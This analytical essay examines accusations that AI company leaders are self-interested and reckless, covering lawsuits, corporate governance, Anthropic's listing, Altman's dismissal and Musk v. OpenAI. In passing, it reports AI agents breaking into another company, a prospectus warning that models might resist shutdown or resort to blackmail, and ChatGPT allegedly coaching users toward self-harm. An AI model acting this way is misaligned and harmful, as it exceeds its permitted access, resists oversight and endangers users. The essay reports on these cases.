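# Are AI company leaders self-interested and reckless? The accusations and the evidence

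## What AI companies are accused of, and by whom

The leaders of the leading AI companies have said for years that their technology could end in catastrophe, while competing to make it more powerful. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Campaign groups cited both remarks when they sued five AI companies in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

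Altman sees no contradiction between building AI and calling for limits on it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Others find this hard to take seriously. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, likened the news of Altman's concern to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies that set the pace. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, was gentler, but she too wanted to know what a company that issues such warnings will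 do differently.

This gap between words and conduct has led to the broad accusation that the companies and their leaders are self-interested and reckless. The people who make it are very different from one another, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### The companies and their leaders

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Accusers most often name OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes the Claude models; its initial public offering in November 2026 was the biggest in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to his company SpaceX, and recent reports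 call it SpaceXAI or SpaceX Super Intelligence. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, sells the chips that much of this work runs on.

These leaders disagree about how far to hold back. By July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. On 12 September Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower development. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

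Huang and Zuckerberg want to keep developing AI at full speed, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Yet Wang, Zuckerberg's AI chief, warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down.

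### The accusers and what they want

Former researchers are the accusers who know the companies best. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and testified to the New York City Council in October, alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that they described a reckless culture and called for more oversight. Staff whom the companies sent to the same hearing told the council that they were intensely focused on safety. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that these staff could not say how large the risk was.

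OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who had worked on monitoring its models. In a public letter of 8 October, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host independent auditors permanently. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the letter, the three also claimed that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, The Straits Times reported.

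Campaign groups mostly want the work to stop. In the November lawsuit, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has had a similar worry for longer. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built with present methods would go catastrophically wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

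One campaign concerns OpenAI's charitable assets rather than catastrophe. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California law requires a nonprofit's resources to serve the public. In *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the San Francisco Foundation explained that a coalition it belongs to therefore wants the state to make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars in those assets to other nonprofits before investors get them.

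State attorneys general have so far focused on OpenAI and on harm that has already happened. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and named Altman as well as the company. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana followed in October, each in its own court. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That last demand is surprising in a consumer-protection case and is close to what the campaigners want.

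The states had been fighting over social media before these suits. Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported OpenAI's replies. The company told the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, and told Bonta that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The attorneys general also want to keep their own powers. In November 2025, 36 of them asked Congress not to override state laws on AI, according to *Attorney General Bonta,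 Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

Other critics, such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by keeping out competitors. LeCun fears that a few companies will control the technology through which everyone gets information. Huang has called the fears of a takeover "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*), and Donald Trump has called them a hoax. Unlike LeCun, who is concerned about who would hold the power afterwards, Huang and Trump do not want the rules that the warnings might bring.

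Lastly, the executives accuse one another. Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, sued it over its departure from its nonprofit mission. By early 2025 the case was so broad that Bonta was a party to it and had asked the judge to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a milder complaint from OpenAI about its rivals. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants a common standard so that the more cautious company does not fall behind.

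### Five claims in one accusation

Most accusers make several charges in one breath. Bonta blamed the cyberattack on a culture at OpenAI "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", words that CBS News quoted in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a charge about motive and a charge about danger, attached to a lawsuit about conduct. The claims are easier to test apart:

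1. The leaders act from narrow self-interest, that is, for their own money, power or standing where this conflicts with the interests of others.
2. They are reckless: they knowingly take a substantial risk to others that nothing justifies.
3. They break their promises about safety.
4. They break the law, or bend it.
5. Competition does not excuse them.

The second claim, recklessness, requires showing that leaders knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. Someone who fails to take reasonable care is negligent even if they were unaware of the risk. The cyberattack was a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, so whether OpenAI's managers were reckless depends largely on what they knew beforehand.

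The third claim concerns voluntary commitments, public promises about safety that no law required when the companies made them. Many of these appear in a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The most demanding kind is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot make its risks acceptable. The fifth claim involves race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because its rivals might.

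None of the five accusations follows from the others. A chief executive who cares only about the value of his shares is selfish, but he may test every model carefully because a disaster would make the shares worthless. A leader who gives her fortune away and sincerely expects AI to cure cancer may still be reckless if she risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. A company that drops a promised test because a better one has come along breaks its word but endangers nobody. A company that files a safety report late through a clerical error may break the law without any bad motive. And "our rivals would have done it" can be a poor defense even if the company did nothing wrong.

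Two of the claims are related. Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, so a company would not be reckless if pressure from rivals really justified the risk, say because a less careful company would otherwise get there first. Competition is therefore mainly a defence against the second claim. It is much harder to see how a rival's conduct could justify misleading customers about a product.

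The accusers also disagree about what the leaders' warnings show. The campaign groups treat them as admissions that the leaders know the danger and carry on anyway. Some sceptics see the same warnings as exaggeration that serves the companies. If the leaders do not believe their own warnings, they may be dishonest, but it is harder to show that they knowingly risk everyone's life. An accuser who wants to press both charges against the same leader therefore needs to explain what that leader believes.

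### What counts as evidence

Internal documents and sworn testimony deserve the most weight, because people usually write internal documents before there is a dispute to win, and lying under oath is a crime. Official filings come next. Those a company makes under a legal duty of accuracy are better evidence than complaints, which contain one side's allegations. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on California's complaint.

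Outside audits rank third. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the July cyberattack, and an auditor in that position sees only what the company lets it see. Amodei now wants a law that would place evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Axios reporting.

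Companies' own reports are weaker evidence than audits, but they are more credible when they go against the company's interest. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into another company is easier to believe than its statement that a pause in training came at a "real competitive cost", because the disclosure did not benefit the company.

Named insiders are weaker sources than these. They know the company from the inside and stake their reputations on what they say, but each saw only part of it, and some have a quarrel with a former employer. Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI cites a breach of trust. Both sides could be describing the same conversations. Anonymous reports are weaker still, since a reader cannot tell who is talking or why.

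The last kind of evidence is inference from incentives. When Altman and Amodei raised the alarm in September, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain, in an article that ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The question is fair, but the answer gives only a possible motive, and the accusers have incentives too: Musk competes with OpenAI, Huang sells chips, and most attorneys general have to win elections. Acting against one's incentives is better evidence of motive. The companies present their pauses and delays as costly signals, meaning acts that reveal a motive because someone without it would not accept the sacrifice.

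### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI begins as a nonprofit with the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT and sets off the current AI boom. |
| By February 2025 | Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is before a federal judge in California. |
| 25 November 2025 | A group of 36 state attorneys general asks Congress not to override state AI laws. |
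| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI. |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI announces that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. |
| 12 September 2026 | Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman and Musk voice support for a slowdown. |
| October 2026 | The three researchers whom OpenAI fired publish their letter, and eight more states sue the company. |
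| 12–16 November 2026 | Campaign groups sue five AI companies, and California sues OpenAI. |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model; Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence. |

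## Self-interest: what the leaders stand to gain, and what the record shows about their motives

The people who run AI companies stand to gain enormously if those companies succeed, and none of them denies it. But the prospect of gain doesn't by itself prove that they act out of narrow self-interest.

### What would prove a selfish motive

Money is the easiest motive to measure, but leaders may also want control or fame. A founder who gives away his fortune but keeps his votes still decides what the company builds, and that power, or the fame of having built the technology first, may matter more to him than the money did. Executives also act out of loyalty to their company. An executive who hides a fault to protect his colleagues' jobs may gain nothing himself, although the public is no better off for it.

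Motivated reasoning, in which a person's interests bias what he sincerely believes, is less clear-cut. A chief executive who would be ruined by a two-year pause may find the arguments against it unusually convincing and never notice why. He is not lying, but his confidence is poor evidence about whether the pause is a good idea. The commentator Herbst argued in *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) that the leaders do fear catastrophe, but race anyway because each thinks he would develop AI more safely than his rivals. Herbst may be right, but that belief is also convenient for a chief executive, because it justifies exactly what he would do if he only wanted to win.

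A leader can stand to gain from a decision without having made it for that reason. The best proof of self-interest would be a choice that benefited the leader and that the company's stated mission could not explain, such as signing a supply contract with a firm the leader owns when a competitor had offered better terms. Building a more powerful model as fast as possible may make a leader money, but someone who sincerely believed that careful people had to stay at the frontier would do the same. Some critics see leaders' public warnings about AI as marketing, but the mission could explain those too.

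This standard favors the leaders. A mission as broad as benefiting humanity can explain almost anything an AI company does, so a choice that fits the mission may still have been selfish.

### What the leaders own and control

For years Altman answered the charge of greed by saying that he owned none of OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in the company and that his pay was enough for health insurance. He held no shares directly, but OpenAI said on its website that year that he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 did not give him a stake. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so unlike Anthropic it has not had to publish its executives' holdings.

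The description of Altman as having "no equity" in OpenAI was a poor guide to what he stood to gain, because most of his wealth is in other companies, some of which deal with OpenAI or sell what AI companies need. He has chaired Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion, and data centres use a great deal of electricity. He was also a large shareholder in Reddit in May 2024, when it agreed to let OpenAI use its users' posts. OpenAI said at the time that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. That is how a well-run company handles a conflict of interest, and OpenAI had an obvious use for the data, so the deal falls well short of proving that self-interest drove it.

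Anthropic's founders are much richer on paper, and their exact shareholdings are public. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders together own about 10% of it, worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and kept roughly 240 million. Each founder therefore took about $280 million in cash and kept almost 99% of their shares.

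Each founder has also pledged 80% of his or her personal equity to philanthropic causes, Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reported. The pledge is a costly signal to the extent that they keep it. The remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion per founder at the offer price. The pledge is also weak evidence that they will give up control, because a donor can keep the votes on donated shares. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors direct gifts to charities, though these make up less than 2% of the shares he votes.

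A founder's financial stake can bias his judgment even if he is generous. If he believes that his donations will save lives, every rise in the share price seems to save more of them, and slowing down starts to look harmful to the poor or the sick. His pledge to donate makes greed a less likely explanation of his conduct, but it doesn't make this bias less likely.

The founders' control rests on an unusual set of share classes. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, explained what each class does:

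| Class | Who holds it | What it gives the holder |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | A share in the profits, and votes |
| N | Amazon, Google and a public benefit fund | A share in the profits, without votes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the founders own jointly | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The power to elect certain directors |
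| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters |

The founders' ordinary shares add another 1.6% of the votes each, bringing their combined share to about 61%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, would own about 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, but they cannot use their Class N shares to outvote anyone.

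Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta. In 2025 he owned about 13% of its shares but had roughly 60% of the votes. Musk kept control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, when it went public in June 2026. Such control is consistent with a wish for power. It also means a chief executive cannot use shareholder pressure as an excuse, because shareholders cannot dismiss him. If Zuckerberg or Amodei decided to spend a year on safety at the expense of profit, shareholders could not stop him.

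Creditors and suppliers might put pressure on AI company leaders. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's commitments without any sales, but it has to keep growing to meet the later ones. These commitments give its chief executive a strong reason to believe that the next model is safe enough to sell, whether he is selfless or greedy.

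The listing also gives the founders a financial reason to be careful, because they cannot sell most of their remaining shares for up to 365 days. A founder who cared only about his fortune would want to avoid any disaster that could make the share price collapse in that time, but he would not worry about a danger that takes five years to appear.

### Can the companies' structures restrain their leaders?

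Both OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they had foreseen financial pressure and had set themselves up to resist it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board originally controlled the business. In October 2025, the company turned that business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received 27%. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

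The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring plan, and they used that power to win concessions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state and give notice of major changes. The coalition that wants billions of dollars moved to other charities thinks Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, settled for too little.

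On paper, these powers are stronger than almost anything else in American business. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. A director who has approved a launch at one meeting is unlikely to forbid it at the next. The states required the Foundation to have at least two directors without a seat on the company's board within a year, which helps, but two directors cannot outvote the rest.

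Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness. Its status as a public benefit corporation mostly permits its directors to weigh the public's interests against shareholders', rather than forcing them to favor the public. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's high offer merely because they distrusted him with a public forum, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that. Experts told the outlet that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance, so members of the public harmed by a model could not sue on those grounds.

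The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold Anthropic's directors accountable. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its single Class T share cannot be sold or earn anything. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, not the majority of four that news reports often credit it with electing. The ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have to break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

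So the trust cannot form a majority that the founders oppose. thezvi noted that if it tried to defy them some other way, the founders and employees together could overrule it. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it is a sensible body for corporate governance but not particularly strong on AI safety.

When *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported on the coming listing in June, the fear was that outside investors would override the mission. The final structure guards against that rather well, but it does little to protect the public from the founders. One defense is that the public is safer with the founders in charge if they are more careful than the market. But the public's protection then depends on the founders' character, and the structure was supposed to remove that dependence.

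### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful source of evidence about motive because a company that misleads investors in one can face expensive lawsuits. It uses the defined term "Company Purpose" for Anthropic's mission, and the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term. Anthropic also warned investors that it might not achieve that purpose.

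Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also acknowledged that once models help build their successors, new ones could arrive too fast for it to evaluate properly. David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards autonomous AI while admitting that safety might fall behind.

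Lawyers write risk sections to protect a company from later lawsuits, and they list every risk they can think of, so these passages are neither a confession nor proof of conscience. thezvi, however, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment failures as ordinary engineering problems, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, apparently to look like a normal company.

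His most troubling finding concerns the business plan. As he reads it, Anthropic told investors that it intends to have its AI improve itself, that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't, and that it will slow down only if the industry does too. On the day of the listing, however, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If self-improvement becomes both essential to the business and unsafe, Anthropic cannot honor both statements. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a delay in training, which is mild evidence that he meant his public promise.

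Some of Anthropic's former sympathisers have already made up their minds about its founders' motives. Safety advocates published an open letter that called the listing a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", and Coxon joined a protest outside the company's headquarters that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The advocates accuse the founders of wanting power more than money, which is the more plausible accusation given the pledge and the Class F share. But the founders would also have wanted the share's votes for the mission's sake, so the votes alone cannot show whether they cared about power or the mission.

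### Altman's removal and the agreements that silenced staff

OpenAI's original structure was tested on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to do this. Within three days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft had offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. Altman returned on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

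The letter is weaker evidence of Altman's honesty than it looks, because his dismissal had endangered a sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many signers must have admired him, and many also had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI's charter mattered little to them compared with either.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, described the board's findings in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that he held the fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. If so, the omission raises doubts about his candour with the board but is little evidence of greed.

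The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had worked with others to compile about 70 pages of internal messages and documents for the board, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety. Much of this material dates from before any public quarrel, but Sutskever and his colleagues chose what to include, and he soon publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal. Neither he nor Toner is a neutral witness. Sutskever later founded a rival company, and weeks before the dismissal Altman had complained about a paper of Toner's that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

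The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about product safety or the company's finances. This is the closest thing to an independent finding, and it favours Altman, but it is hard to check. OpenAI published no full report, and The New Yorker found that WilmerHale had not released a written one. Altman recalled that the new directors heard the details in oral briefings, though someone involved disputed that.

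The agreements that came to light in May 2024 are more damaging. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and the documents allowed it to cancel their vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said that he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been embarrassed as chief executive. The news site Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. Their filing included the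 allegation that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about what he knew.

Altman may have signed the document without reading it, so the claim that he lied remains an allegation. OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity gave it no reason to stop former safety researchers from describing what they saw. The agreements served the company's reputation, and through it the value of its shares. Of everything on the public record, using them comes closest to a choice that only self-interest explains. But that interest was the company's, and the agreements are evidence of Altman's own motives only if he knew about them.

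### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a way to enrich themselves, and the case looked likely to settle that question under oath. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

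Musk was a badly compromised accuser. He founded xAI in 2023, and the remedies he sought against OpenAI would have crippled xAI's most important competitor. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which answered the suspicion that he wanted the money but not the suspicion that he wanted to eliminate a rival. In early 2018 he had proposed to take control of OpenAI himself, through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding it into Tesla, his car company, so he had not objected to a for-profit company on principle. xAI also began as a public benefit corporation but had quietly given up that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI over its mission.

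OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to throw out the main claims before trial. It argued that Musk had no standing to enforce a charitable trust, that no such trust existed, and that he had brought his fraud claims too late. These were reasonable legal defences, and none required OpenAI to address its leaders' motives.

The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no decisive evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

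The private papers released in the litigation are more revealing than the testimony. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit arm, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He feared that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over the most powerful AI. He also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his reasons kept changing. Sutskever and Brockman suspected both men of wanting control, and they knew them well and had no lawsuit in view at the time.

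In a private journal entry from that autumn, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI has accused Musk of quoting the journal selectively. Still, the entry is direct evidence that Brockman was thinking about money while deciding the future of a nonprofit, which his incentives alone could not show. It does not show that personal gain decided the matter. OpenAI also had a good reason to seek investors, since donations could not pay for the computing it needed.

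The jury never had to weigh any of this, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict at once. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors had stopped at the first question on their form. The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the first claim could not rest on harm he suffered before August 2021, or the second on harm before August 2022.

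Both sides then claimed more than the verdict supported. Musk said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that only the date was in question, but no court has found that they did so. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury made no such finding, though Musk's history makes the claim easy to believe. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* drew a more useful lesson, that relying on private individuals is a poor way to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. The officials responsible for doing so had declined to join Musk. California's attorney general refused in April 2025 and negotiated his own settlement six months later.

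Musk promised to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described a different appeal as under way in the summer, one by xAI in a dispute over trade secrets. If the nonprofit case reaches the appeal judges, they will probably consider only when a reasonable donor should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

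## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them

Companies usually play down the dangers of their products. Several AI companies instead warn that theirs could cause a catastrophe, and some critics suspect that they do so out of self-interest rather than candour. These critics disagree about how the companies benefit from the warnings.

On one view, the warnings are marketing:

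1. Only an extraordinarily powerful product could threaten humanity.
2. Customers and investors pay more for a powerful product.
3. So warnings of catastrophe make a company more valuable, and its leaders issue them for that reason.

On another, they are a distraction:

1. The public has limited attention, and talk of extinction uses some of it up.
2. The harms AI already causes are the ones that could bring lawsuits and new rules soon.
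3. So talk of extinction protects the companies from scrutiny, and their leaders encourage it for that reason.

The most common view is that the companies want regulatory capture:

1. If governments believe AI could be catastrophic, they will let only companies that meet expensive safety rules build it.
2. The largest companies can afford those rules and newcomers cannot.
3. So the warnings protect the largest companies from competition, and their leaders issue them for that reason.

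The premises of each argument show at most that the warnings are profitable, not that leaders issue them for that reason. Profitable warnings may also be true, just as a locksmith who sells more locks by warning about burglars may be right about the burglars.

### Marketing and distraction

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, suggested that warnings of catastrophe might excite sceptical investors before Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, because a system able to destroy humanity sounds like one able to do amazing things. He argued that Musk, Altman and Amodei would shut their companies down if they believed what they were saying, and he compared the companies to a fertiliser maker that finds out its product causes cancer, announces the fact and keeps shipping it. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that the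 investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the housing crash of 2008, has called the warnings "hype and puffery".

Baker's comparison leaves out competition. A fertiliser maker who closes his factory ends the harm his product does, but an AI chief executive may expect his rivals to carry on without him. The executive is also warning mostly about models that nobody has built yet. He can therefore believe his own warnings and still stay in business, whether or not that is the right decision. He could also keep selling his present models and hold back the next one, an option Baker doesn't consider.

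Baker's point about the timing is better supported, since Anthropic's record listing came ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. But as thezvi complained, Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly. This suggests that Anthropic didn't expect warnings of extinction to help sell its shares, since the prospectus was its best chance to use them for that purpose.

Baker's later writing also makes it harder to see whom the advertising is for. In November, *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) argued that almost nobody has any use for the most powerful models, because cheap Chinese ones can handle most tasks. Baker put the price of a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) at $2 to $8 for leading American models and $0.07 to $2 for the top Chinese ones. Those figures came from Google's Gemini chatbot, so they are rough. If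 he is right, boasting about power would impress few customers, leaving investors as the only audience. But Anthropic's revenue suggests that he overstates the case.

The companies' treatment of their own staff also counts against the marketing theory. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees about existential risk, and most of those who spoke were former employees. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this to pressure on current staff to keep quiet, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company that wanted to spread fear would not silence the employees who felt it most. Companies do like to control their message, so Anthropic might want only its chief executive to sound the alarm, but that would be an odd way to run a publicity campaign.

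Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, supports the distraction theory. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside dangers that exist today, and gave the example of military systems that already kill people. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Mensch, who competes with the companies he is criticising, thinks AI's influence over how people think and vote is the more urgent danger.

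If the warnings were meant to distract people from present harms, they have mostly failed. In the month after Amodei's essay, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to users, and the following month California sued over a cyberattack. The pollster David Shor found that voters' concern about AI rose as much in one week of September as it had in the whole previous year, and that 80% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses. Fear of extinction seems to have made people more suspicious of AI in general.

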